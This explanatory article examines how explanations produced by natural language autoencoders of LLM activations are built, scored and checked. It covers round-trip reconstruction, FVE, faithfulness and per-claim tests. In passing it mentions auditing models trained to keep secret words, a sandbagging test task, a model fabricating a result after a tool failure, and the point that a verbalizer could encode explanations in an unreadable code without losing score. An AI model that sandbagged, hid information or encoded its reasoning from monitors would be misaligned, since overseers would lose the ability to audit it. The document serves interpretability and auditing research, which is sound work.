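# Verifying explanations of AI model internals: what round-trip checks can and cannot show

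## What an explanation of a model's internals claims

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained AI model between its input and its output. Some newer tools describe this in plain English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presented the best known of these tools, the natural language autoencoder. It scores each description of an internal state by how well a second model can rebuild the state from the words alone. Auditors already use such descriptions to examine new models before release, according to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), so it matters whether the descriptions are right. But a few lines of English can contain very different kinds of claims, and evidence for one kind may not support another.

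### Activations

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a series of layers, or stages of calculation. After each layer, the model has a list of numbers for each token, called an activation, which typically contains thousands of entries. Researchers treat this list as a vector, a direction in a space with one dimension per entry. The target model is the model whose activations they want to explain. Bazzani and Mossing, for instance, work with Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, and their basic object of study is the activation after layer 24 at a single token.

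Anyone who runs the model can print out these numbers, but they come without meanings. The blog Astral Codex Ten recounts that researchers first looked for neurons (single units of the network) that each stood for one concept, and didn't find such a neat match. Instead, combinations of neurons represent concepts. In the blog's toy example, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". This lets a model represent far more concepts than it has neurons, but it also means that no single number has a meaning on its own.

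Two older tools recover some of the meaning. One is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property from activations. To detect cats, they might average the activations from many texts about cats and then measure how closely a new activation points in the same direction as that average. Their choice of texts limits the quality of the result.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that its training rewards only the rebuilding. A person or another model therefore has to name the directions afterwards by looking at the texts where each is most active. Some of these names proved too specific. For example, a direction that researchers had taken to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring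 passage.

A probe yields a score, and a sparse autoencoder yields a weighted list of named features. An explanation in free English is not restricted to a fixed form, which makes it appealing but also allows it to describe things that are not in the model's internals.

### Three kinds of claim

Take an invented case. A user writes to an AI assistant: "My grandmother is 84 and takes warfarin. Can she have ibuprofen for her knee?" Researchers extract the activation at the final question mark, and a tool produces this explanation:

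> The user is asking about giving ibuprofen to their mother, who takes warfarin. The state represents a danger of bleeding. The model is preparing a cautious answer because it suspects a safety test.

The statements about the drugs and the mother are claims about the input, the danger of bleeding is a claim about the state, and the suspicion of a test is part of a claim about the processing. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, sorts claims along these lines and observes that only claims about the input can be checked without some access to what the model knows. Anyone can check those against the transcript, where the message shows that the patient is a grandmother.

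No transcript settles what the activation encodes. The word "bleeding" does not occur in the message, yet the state may well represent the danger. The reverse also happens: the message gives the patient's age, but the model may have dropped that detail by the time it reaches the question mark, and then "the state encodes that the patient is 84" is false although the text supports it. Denamganaï makes the idea exact. Let π be one run of the model, with its weights, input and computation, and let A(π) be the set of statements true of that run. The statements that an activation h settles are those true of every run that could have produced h:

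A(h) = ⋂ { A(π′) : π′ produces h }

If a message about a mother and a message about a grandmother could both produce the same activation, the activation doesn't determine which relative the message was about, even when the transcript makes this clear.

Claims about processing concern causes, plans and intentions. A transcript contains none of these, but researchers can test some of them by running the model again. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B a series of 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark and asked again. If the answer changed, the mark had influenced it. They then had a judge model try to tell from the explanation alone whether the mark had influenced the answer. An earlier test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used similar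 question lists, but the explanation only had to reveal whether the squares marked right or wrong answers, which a reader can work out from the questions alone.

A claim that a model suspects it is being tested is even harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that such a suspicion cannot be observed, and that detectable errors in claims about the input are a reason to worry about claims they cannot check.

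### Criteria for grading

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, gave explanations to three judge models. The first answered questions using only the explanation, the second compared each claim with the source text, and the third looked only at the writing. For four autoencoders that Anthropic had released, the first judge answered 79 to 86% of classification questions about the source text correctly, while the second found 76 to 93% of the claims unsupported or contradicted by that text. In one case, the source gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation was correctly about someone's real name but gave several wrong names. Not all of the claims the second judge flagged are necessarily false, because a true claim about the model's internal state, such as the danger of bleeding, could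 also count as unsupported by the text. Still, an explanation can evidently be both informative and unreliable, which a single overall grade would hide.

Six criteria cover most of what people want from an explanation. It is *readable* if a person can follow it and finds it believable, whether or not it is true. It is *accurate* if each of its claims is true. Accuracy alone is easy to achieve, because "the model is processing text" is true of every activation, so an explanation should also be *specific*. Denamganaï measures a claim's informativeness as −log μ, where μ is the share of activations of which the claim is true. With logarithms to base 2, a claim true of every activation scores 0, a claim true of half scores 1, and a claim true of one in 1,024 scores 10.

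In practice, there is a tradeoff between accuracy and specificity. Bazzani and Mossing found that rewarding true claims and penalizing false ones throughout training made explanations vague and hedged, so they used this reward only in a short final phase. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise found that statements about a text's theme were right more often than statements about its details.

An explanation is *sufficient* if it contains enough information to pick out the activation it came from. A sufficient explanation can still contain false claims.

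An explanation is *complete* if it covers everything the state encodes, which is a distant goal. Most natural language autoencoders read one layer, and other layers may hold more information. Bazzani and Mossing examined models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret word. For six words, an activation from an early layer revealed the word more reliably than one from layer 24. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that some of the information in an activation may be impossible to put into words.

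Šekrst and Geld define an explanation as *faithful* when the role it assigns to a state is the role the state plays in producing the output.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Readers easily mistake a plausible explanation for a faithful one. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) drew the distinction that researchers still use between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. A text generator trained on explanations written by people will produce plausible ones, but that training does not tie them to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning, and the worst outcome may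 be an explanation that is persuasive but wrong.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Showing that users make better decisions with explanations than without does not establish faithfulness either. They describe a fictional system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Its users would do better at their task because they would trust the sensible-looking highlights, but the highlights would be unrelated to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it departs from the model. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is, and for which tasks and inputs.

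Without human ratings, researchers rely on indirect tests. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, asked models for explanations that could be checked. In their illustration, a model that has rejected a job applicant is asked to edit the résumé just enough to change its verdict. The model then judges the edited résumé in a new session, with no memory of the request. If the verdict changes, the explanation counts as faithful. Such tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem.

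An explanation of how a model processes its input must match the model's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case in which two research teams studied the same task and proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same model, though both explanations looked valid. Their companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), therefore distinguishes behavioral faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where their intermediate steps also agree.

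### The invented explanation, graded

In the warfarin example, researchers might have evidence beyond the transcript. One probe might detect information about bleeding risk in the activation, and another might detect the patient's age. The researchers might also remove from the activation whatever distinguishes a test from ordinary use and find that the model gives the same cautious answer.

| Criterion | Grade | Reason |
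|---|---|---|
| Readable | Pass | The sentences are plain and the story is believable. |
| Specific | Pass | Very few activations come from questions about ibuprofen and warfarin. |
| Accurate | Mixed | The drugs are right, and the probe supports the danger of bleeding. The patient is the grandmother, not the mother. |
| Sufficient | Pass | Among activations from a thousand unrelated conversations, the two drugs would single this one out. |
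| Faithful | Fail | The cautious answer does not depend on any suspicion of a test. |
| Complete | Fail | The patient's age is in the state and missing from the explanation. |

Someone who saw only the explanation would have no reason to doubt any of it. Checking it against the transcript shows that it names the wrong relative. An auditor would care most about the claim that the model was cautious because it suspected a test, and only changing the model's internal state shows that this claim is false. Even that experiment refutes only the causal part of the claim, since the model might have represented a suspicion that made no difference to its answer.

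### An earlier method: predicting a neuron from its label

Researchers were scoring English descriptions of model internals before anyone tried to describe whole activations. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) worked on single neurons, each of which yields one number per token. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the procedure in *Automated Interpretability*, the explainer, GPT-4, received passages of text with the neuron's activity on each token and wrote a short label for what the neuron fires on. GPT-4 then simulated the neuron by using the label to predict its activity on a set of texts. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. In an announcement under the same title, OpenAI released labels for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. Over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

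This is a real test because a badly wrong label makes bad predictions, but a label can score well and still be inaccurate. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) sampled 300 of the labels that had scored 0.8 or more. For each label, they checked whether the neuron fired on sentences containing things the label covers, and whether the label covered sentences on which the neuron fired. On average, the neuron fired on 64% of what its label covered, and the label covered 50% of what made the neuron fire. Labels paired with neurons at random did far worse, so the original labels carried some information about their neurons. But within this top group, higher scores did not go with better labels (the correlation was −0.1).

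Part of the reason is that the score rested on only ten passages, five where the neuron was most active and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues consider a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001", which is half wrong. The five most active passages all contain "2000", so they fit the label perfectly. If a share p of all passages contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages reveals the mistake is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or about 5p when p is small. With p at one in 10,000, the mistake would go undetected about 1,999 times out of 2,000.

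The other weakness is that a label can name something that merely accompanies what the neuron responds to. A larger sample of the same kind of text would not fix this. Suppose a neuron fires on any four-digit number beginning with 19, and its label is "years of the twentieth century". Nearly every such number in ordinary prose is a year, so the label predicts the neuron's firing almost perfectly there, but it would fail in a parts catalog. OpenAI acknowledged that the labels describe a correlation and that even high-scoring ones could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

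The labels also leave out how a neuron's activity affects later parts of the model. In OpenAI's example, the model might use a neuron that fires on periods to capitalize the next word or to count sentences. "Fires on periods" predicts the neuron's activity equally well in both cases. Huang and colleagues tested neurons' causal effects by intervening on them. They gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", replaced the value of a neuron with a "years" label by the value it takes for a different year, and checked whether the answer changed to match. Across their tests, they found no evidence that the neurons had the causal roles the labels suggested. This may partly reflect the choice to label single neurons, since Huang and colleagues suspect that the important structure is spread across many of them. It may be better to describe a whole activation than a single neuron, but a whole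 activation is much harder to predict token by token from a label.

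## How the round trip is built and scored

A natural language autoencoder has a harder task than predicting a single neuron, because it must rebuild every number in an activation from a text description. Researchers can collect as many activations as they like, but nobody has a set with correct descriptions to train on. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an introduction for general readers by the company that makes the Claude models, reconstruction therefore stands in for a direct check of accuracy.

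The name comes from the autoencoder, an older kind of network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a restricted code. Without the restriction, the network could simply copy the input, as Šekrst and Geld explain, so the restriction forces it to find a concise description. Here the code is English text instead of the usual list of numbers.

### From activation to text and back

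The method uses three copies of one language model. The target model stays frozen and only supplies activations. The verbalizer turns an activation into an explanation, and the reconstructor turns the explanation back into an activation. In the warfarin example, researchers would record the target model's activation h at the final question mark and pass it to the verbalizer, which never receives the user's message.

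A language model normally takes in tokens and first looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the verbalizer a fixed prompt that asks for four or five snippets describing a vector, with a placeholder token where the vector belongs. To insert the activation, they replace the placeholder's embedding with it, scaled to a fixed length.

The results depend noticeably on this length. For open models, a workable choice is the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the chosen layer, which is much longer than a typical embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that a long vector passes through the verbalizer's early layers almost unchanged until it reaches the depth where the model normally handles activations of this kind.

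The verbalizer then generates its explanation one token at a time, drawing each at random from its predicted probabilities, so the same activation can produce different explanations on different runs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep the text under 500 tokens, and Bazzani and Mossing cap it at 150.

The reconstructor is a copy of the target model that stops at the layer the activation came from. It processes the explanation inside a short fixed prompt, which presents it as a text to be summarized. The researchers take the reconstructor's own activation a at the last token of this prompt and apply an affine map, which multiplies by a learned matrix W and adds a learned vector b:

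ĥ = Wa + b

The result, ĥ, is the rebuilt activation. Šekrst and Geld explain that the map is necessary because a is the state of a model that has just read a description, while h is the state of a model in the middle of the original text. These two kinds of state lie in different regions of the same space, and the map takes states from the first region to the second.

Training aims to make the average squared distance between the two vectors as small as possible:

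L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers compute the distance for one activation by subtracting the vectors entry by entry, squaring the differences and adding them up. They then average this distance over many activations and over the explanations the verbalizer might produce for each. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale all activations to length 1 beforehand, so the loss depends on an activation's direction but not its original length.

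The verbalizer's input does not have to match what the reconstructor rebuilds. Bazzani and Mossing gave their verbalizer activations from layers 8 to 35, plus a weighted average of activations from earlier in the text, but had the reconstructor rebuild only layer 24. They also tried rebuilding several layers and saw no clear benefit. With a single target layer, the verbalizer can draw on information from elsewhere in the model, but reporting that information raises the score only if it helps rebuild layer 24.

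### Three scores

A raw error of 0.15 means little by itself, because some sets of activations vary much more than others. Researchers therefore compare the error with that of a trivial system that ignores its input and always returns the average activation h̄. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Suppose the activations' average squared distance from their mean is 0.50, and the reconstructions' average squared error is 0.15. Then FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. Perfect reconstructions score 1, the trivial system scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

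The choice of texts affects the FVE. If the same reconstructor had the same error of 0.15 on a more uniform set of texts, where activations lay only 0.30 from their mean, its FVE would drop to 0.50. This complicates comparisons between a model and its fine-tuned versions (copies that have had further training). To address this, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) computes the mean and variance once, from the original model's activations on neutral prompts, and uses them for every version.

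Some researchers instead report the cosine of the angle between h and ĥ, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Plain cosine tends to overstate how good the reconstruction is because activations from one layer often share a large common component. In the example, with all vectors at length 1, an average squared error of 0.15 corresponds to an average cosine of 1 − 0.15/2 = 0.925, but a system that always returned the average direction would score about 0.71.

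Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, corrects for this by measuring how well reconstructions match the wrong activations. The average cosine for these mismatched pairs is the floor, and the score becomes

(cosine − floor) / (1 − floor)

If the example's reconstructions have the same average as the original activations, the floor is 0.50 and the rescaled score is 0.85. (Dingeto uses a centered cosine, which subtracts the average first. In this example that would also give 0.85.)

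| Score | Always returning the average | Example reconstructions | Perfect reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FVE | 0 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Plain cosine | 0.71 | 0.925 | 1 |
| Rescaled cosine | 0 | 0.85 | 1 |

Identical reconstructions can thus score anywhere from 0.70 to 0.925, so scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same measure. Dingeto measured a rescaled cosine of 0.84 for an autoencoder that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released for the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The autoencoder's documentation, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, gives an FVE of 0.752 on the kind of text it was trained on.

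### Training the two models

Copies of the target model cannot do either job without further training. The verbalizer has not been trained to take a middle-layer activation in place of an embedding, so at first it produces nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that training from this point was unstable, so they begin with a warm start. They cut text snippets off at random points and record the target model's activation at the last token of each. Claude Opus 4.5 is given the same snippet and writes a summary of the features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. They then train the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

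Claude has no access to the activations at this stage, so its summaries are educated guesses based on the text. They influence how the verbalizer writes from then on. After the warm start, FVE is typically about 0.3 to 0.4.

The two models then train together, without any further summaries. Each step of this stage has three parts, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe it:

1. Draw a batch of activations and have the verbalizer write a group of explanations for each.
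2. Adjust the reconstructor so that its output for each explanation moves closer to the original activation.
3. Adjust the verbalizer so that explanations with good reconstructions become more likely.

The reconstructor's update is ordinary regression. The input is an explanation, the target is a known vector, and the gradient of the error gives the direction to change each weight to reduce that error. The verbalizer's update can't work this way because the error can't be differentiated through the text. A tiny change in the verbalizer's weights changes the probability of each word, but the words it has already written stay the same, and so does the error.

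Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and receives a numerical reward. In the simplest version, the reward is the negative squared error, −‖h − ĥ‖². For the open models they use GRPO, an algorithm that compares explanations of the same activation with each other. Suppose the verbalizer writes four explanations with errors of 0.30, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10. The average is 0.20, so the update makes the explanation with error 0.10 more likely and the one with error 0.30 less likely, and does not push the other two either way. Because each explanation gets one reward for the whole text, a false sentence in an otherwise useful explanation becomes more likely along with the true ones.

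Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make two changes to this basic reward. One is to use the negative logarithm of the error, so that halving a large error raises the reward as much as halving a small one. They introduced this when a few activations in the open model Gemma-3-27B were far longer than the rest and produced huge errors. They now scale every activation to length 1, so the logarithm is no longer needed for that purpose. In informal tests, removing it slowed training but gave better-written explanations at the same FVE. Bazzani and Mossing use the plain squared error.

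The other change is a penalty that discourages the verbalizer from drifting away from its warm-start style. The full quantity to maximize is

average reward − β · KL(current verbalizer ‖ warm-start verbalizer)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Here it is the average, over texts that the current verbalizer writes, of the logarithm of how much likelier each text has become since the warm start. A text that is now ten times as likely contributes log 10, about 2.3, while a text whose probability has not changed contributes nothing. The constant β, which Bazzani and Mossing set to 0.01, controls the strength of the penalty. In their runs, training lasts 500 steps and each step uses 256 activations with eight explanations per activation, so the verbalizer writes about a million explanations in all.

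Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the training adds about the same amount. Their finished autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8. Others can reproduce scores in this range. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports 0.70 from running the released code on Qwen2.5-7B with a fifth as many documents.

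An FVE of this size is far better than the result of returning the average activation, but that baseline is easy to beat. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the original text and no explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64 on new documents. A verbalizer that recovered those tokens from the activation and quoted them would score about as well as some finished autoencoders. The score alone does not show whether an explanation quotes the text or describes how the model interpreted it.

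### Costs

Training requires reinforcement learning on two large models at once. For Gemma-3-27B, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on two machines with eight H100 chips each. That is about 576 chip-hours, not counting the warm start.

Each autoencoder is also made for one target model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that an auditor is more likely to receive a fine-tuned copy of that model, and that training a new verbalizer for every copy would cost more than the audit. Reusing the old verbalizer may be good enough. The paper tested this on 12 models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. Verbalizers trained only on the original models named the word at 14 to 27% of token positions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also saw good transfer between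 versions of a model, though they did not study it carefully.

Running an autoencoder also takes a lot of compute, since the verbalizer writes around 500 tokens for every activation it explains. Explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens of output, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to do this for much longer transcripts. Auditors therefore have to choose which parts of a long transcript to examine, and may miss something in the rest.

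Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of explanations by averaging activations over a window of neighboring tokens. With windows of 256 tokens, 40 explanations can cover a 10,000-token transcript. Whether averaging hides information depends on how widely it is spread across tokens. In models trained to keep a secret word, explanations mentioned the word mostly at the start of the assistant's turn, so wider windows made it steadily harder to find. When a model invented a result after a tool failed, signs of the invention appeared throughout the made-up passage. Wider windows made these signs easier to detect until the window extended beyond the passage.

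### Earlier and parallel versions

The idea of checking a description by rebuilding the activation predates the 2026 paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. According to their acknowledgments, Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt wrote a proposal for a similar design in 2023 and called it a Consistency Lens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the proposal as independent of their work, though Roger advised them in the early stages. Kit Fraser-Taliente invented their version of the method during a research fellowship at Anthropic.

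Slava Chalnev independently developed nearly the same method, which he called Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about an activation. Cycle consistency is the idea, taken from translation, that a sentence translated into another language and back should roughly match the original. Chalnev worked with middle-layer activations of Qwen3-8B and texts of up to 128 tokens. For the warm start, he used questions about activations and the prediction of nearby tokens, whereas Anthropic's team used summaries. The reward was plain cosine, which reached about 0.8. This is probably a weaker result than an FVE of 0.8, because a cosine of 0.8 would correspond to an FVE of only 0.20 with the spread of activations assumed in the worked example. Real activations may be spread differently.

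Chalnev also ran a retrieval test to check whether a description is specific enough to pick out its own activation. For each of 1,000 activations, the verbalizer wrote a description and the reconstructor turned it back into a vector. In 95.7% of cases, that vector was closer to its own original activation than to any of the others, and in 99.1% its original was among the five nearest. Random guessing would pick the right original 0.1% of the time.

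This is strong evidence that the descriptions carry information about their activations, but Chalnev took it mainly as a sign that the cycle was working and did not conclude that the descriptions were good. They often kept a passage's structure but changed its details. For a story in which Alice gives apples to Bob, one description had Sarah giving away marbles. Such a description can still pass a retrieval test if none of the other 999 activations comes from a similar story.

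Chalnev described limits of the method. The text only has to put the reconstructor in a state like the original, and repeating the original prompt would do this very well. The verbalizer can also add its own reasoning. If it infers from the activation that the target model is partway through a sum, it may work out the answer and report it, and a reader can't tell whether the target model had already computed it.

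The third limit is that a short text loses much of the information in a vector. Linear probes beat the descriptions on all six of Chalnev's classification tasks. On sums with two-digit answers, the descriptions never gave the exact answer and contained its first digit about half the time. A probe on the same activations identified the first digit every time, so the verbalizer had left out information that the activations contained.

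### What the loss leaves out

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state plainly that nothing in the reconstruction loss requires an explanation to be readable, or even to have any connection in meaning with the activation. A short argument shows why. Take any reversible way of rewriting texts, such as a secret dictionary that swaps each word for another. If the verbalizer applies the dictionary to everything it writes, and the reconstructor undoes the swap before doing anything else, every rebuilt vector stays exactly the same. Writing π for the rewriting and π⁻¹ for its reversal,

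L(verbalizer followed by π, π⁻¹ followed by reconstructor) = L(verbalizer, reconstructor)

Consistently replacing English words with gibberish would not change the loss. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs began producing garbled text while their FVE rose. Readability therefore has to come from the warm start and the penalty for drifting away from it.

The same argument applies to truth. If the dictionary swapped only the words "grandmother" and "mother", the explanation of the warfarin question would name the wrong relative in fluent English, as would every other explanation involving either word, and reconstruction would be no worse. If the warm-start verbalizer used the two words correctly, the drift penalty would discourage this swap. But the penalty compares the verbalizer's current wording only with its earlier wording, not with the facts, so it would equally discourage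 correcting a mistake that was there from the start. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that an autoencoder warm-started on deliberately false statements written by Claude reached a final FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 with ordinary summaries.

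## The case for reconstruction as evidence

If an activation can be rebuilt from a text, the text must contain information about that activation. This is the case for the round-trip check, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues support it with experiments in which explanations became more informative as reconstruction improved. The reconstruction loss would not penalize a false word that the verbalizer used consistently, and the researchers do not claim that it would.

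### Why a good reconstruction requires information

If a verbalizer wrote the same fluent paragraph about every activation, the reconstructor would get the same input every time. It could do no better than return the average activation, and the FVE would be 0. An FVE of 0.7 on new activations is possible only if the explanations vary with the activations.

Lek and colleagues connect this to information theory. The mutual information I(h; z) measures how much an explanation z narrows down the activation h, on average:

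I(h; z) = average of log [ p(h | z) / p(h) ]

Here p(h) is the probability of the activation before anyone reads the explanation, and p(h | z) is its probability afterwards. Nobody knows p(h | z), but putting any other distribution in its place can only lower the average. A convenient substitute is a distribution that peaks at the rebuilt activation ĥ and falls off with distance from it. When all vectors have length 1, this gives

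I(h; z) ≥ c − (κ/2) · average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The constant κ sets how quickly the distribution falls off, and c does not depend on the explanations. The average on the right is the reconstruction loss, so lowering the loss raises the minimum amount of information in the explanations.

Chalnev's retrieval test in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* used descriptions to pick one activation out of 1,000 and succeeded 95.7% of the time. Picking one out of 1,000 takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits of information. Fano's inequality, which relates error rates to information, implies that the descriptions carried at least 9.3 of those bits.

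The converse of the bound doesn't hold, because an explanation can be informative without improving reconstruction. Lek and colleagues imagine four equally common activations, pointing left, right, up and down. An explanation that narrows the choice to left or right is true and useful. But the average of left and right is zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no better than it was without the explanation. A poor reconstruction is therefore only weak evidence that an explanation is uninformative.

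### No labels and no leading questions

Most ways of training a model to describe activations need examples with known answers. The oracles in *Activation Oracles* (2025), for instance, train on questions such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", whose answers researchers can look up in the text or in the target model's instructions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that this limits training to a narrow range of cases and leaves researchers hoping the skill carries over to the rest. The round trip needs only activations, and it scores every explanation, including those of states nobody knows how to describe.

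They also argue that a verbalizer avoids the problem of leading questions. If an auditor asks an activation oracle whether the target model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can answer yes just because the question suggests it. A verbalizer gets the same neutral prompt every time, which contains no such hint.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one transcript, explanations described the user as Russian before the message reached the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They then counted mentions of languages in the explanations for five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language (Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish). The explanations mentioned the right language well before the switch and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages,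 so the verbalizer was not bringing up foreign languages at random. The researchers suspected that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the responses in the original language, and they later found training data like this. They doubt they would have thought of the right question to ask an oracle.

Oracles do seem prone to this kind of guessing. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that oracles often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and confidently made things up when pressed for specifics. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of a question changed scores by about 10%. One oracle was asked about a response to a question on bypassing electronic locks, and it made up an explanation about memorable brand names.

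Still, a verbalizer has learned what sort of thing to write. For the warm start, the researchers asked Claude to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each text, a prompt they acknowledge "deliberately leads the witness". The instruction was the same for every text, so it could account for how often explanations describe expectations and plans, but not for why one mentions Russian and not Korean. On Chalnev's worry that the verbalizer adds its own reasoning, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that it has less room to do so than a model that sees the whole transcript.

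### Five tests with known answers

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether better reconstruction means more informative explanations. They chose five tasks in which they could predict what an activation should contain. These included classifying a passage, choosing its true continuation, recovering traits of a user such as gender or occupation, and, in a task called Safety Sandbagging, determining whether an assistant had given its answer out of ethical concern. A grader tried to recover the known fact from the explanation. The researchers repeated the test at several points during the training of autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

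Scores improved with FVE for all three models. Some gains were small. For Opus 4.6, classification accuracy rose from 83% to 86%, so most of it was in place after the warm start, before the reconstruction reward had any effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the missing information may not be in the activation, that the test may be noisy, or that some information may be hard to put into words. They also point out that a language model reading the original text would probably do well on all five tasks. The tests are meant for comparing autoencoders, especially at different stages of one training run.

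FVE is a poor guide to which of two models has the better explanations. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder had the lowest FVE throughout but did best on four of the five tasks. The three autoencoders had different training budgets and target models, so each curve shows only that training helped for that model.

Lek and colleagues found similar gains with a stricter test on three open models. They paired closely related texts and wrote a question that the two texts answer differently. For example, the texts might be "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", with the question of who lent the book. An explanation that conveys only the topic doesn't help answer such a question. At the start of reconstruction training, the right explanation multiplied the probability that a judge model gave to the correct answer by about 1.2 to 1.3, depending on the target model. Later in training, the factor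 was 1.4 to 1.6. Explanations of the paired text became much more misleading over the same period, which suggests that explanations were stating details specific to their own text. Both effects leveled off after about 200 training steps.

Longer training does not help with everything. Bazzani and Mossing followed a wider set of tests through 12 training runs of 500 steps each. Every score rose sharply in the first 100 steps, and then they diverged:

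| What the explanation had to reveal | After step 100 |
|---|---|
| A secret word that the model was trained to keep | Kept improving for most of training |
| A concept that researchers had added to the activations | Kept improving for most of training |
| The age group of a blog's author | Stayed flat |
| Whether a misleading hint had changed the model's answer | Stayed flat |
| The period in which a book was written | Declined |
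| A plausible method behind the answer to a math problem | Declined |

Reconstruction kept improving meanwhile. Bazzani and Mossing think the flat scores may mean that the activations contain little more information on those subjects. They suggest that the other scores declined because the verbalizer has limited space and replaces information that matters to an auditor with information that improves reconstruction more. If so, the link between FVE and usefulness is strong early in training and later depends on what an auditor wants to know.

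### Checking single claims

An auditor usually cares about a particular sentence, and a score for the whole explanation doesn't show whether that sentence is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore looked for signs that distinguish true claims from false ones. They ran the Opus 4.6 autoencoder on ordinary texts, including one about Korean historical records. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted from the explanations the claims that the text could confirm or refute, and judged how specific each was and whether it was true. Haiku was generally reliable but made some mistakes.

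In the deletion test, the researchers removed one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing a claim unrelated to the activation should make little difference. On average, removing true claims did more damage than removing false ones, and removing false claims related to the text did more damage than removing unrelated ones. This is the most direct evidence that the reconstructor responds to truth. But the results were noisy for individual texts, and the researchers call the reconstructor only a weak verifier of single claims.

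The warfarin example suggests one reason for this. "The user is asking about their mother" is false, but it correctly indicates that the message is about a relative. Deleting the sentence removes that information along with the error, so the reconstruction could easily get worse, just as it would for a true claim. A deletion test compares including a claim with leaving it out, whereas the auditor wants to know whether "mother" or "grandmother" is right. Denamganaï compared alternative accounts in this second way, and the true account beat one with a single false claim only 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

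Specificity is a more practical guide to which claims to trust. Claims about a theme, such as "Content concerns Joseon dynasty historical records", were true more often than claims that named a person or quoted the text. Even when the specific claims were false, they were usually close to the subject. For example, one explanation named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a Korean chronicle that the text did not mention. Readers who trust only the themes will make fewer mistakes but learn less about the particular state.

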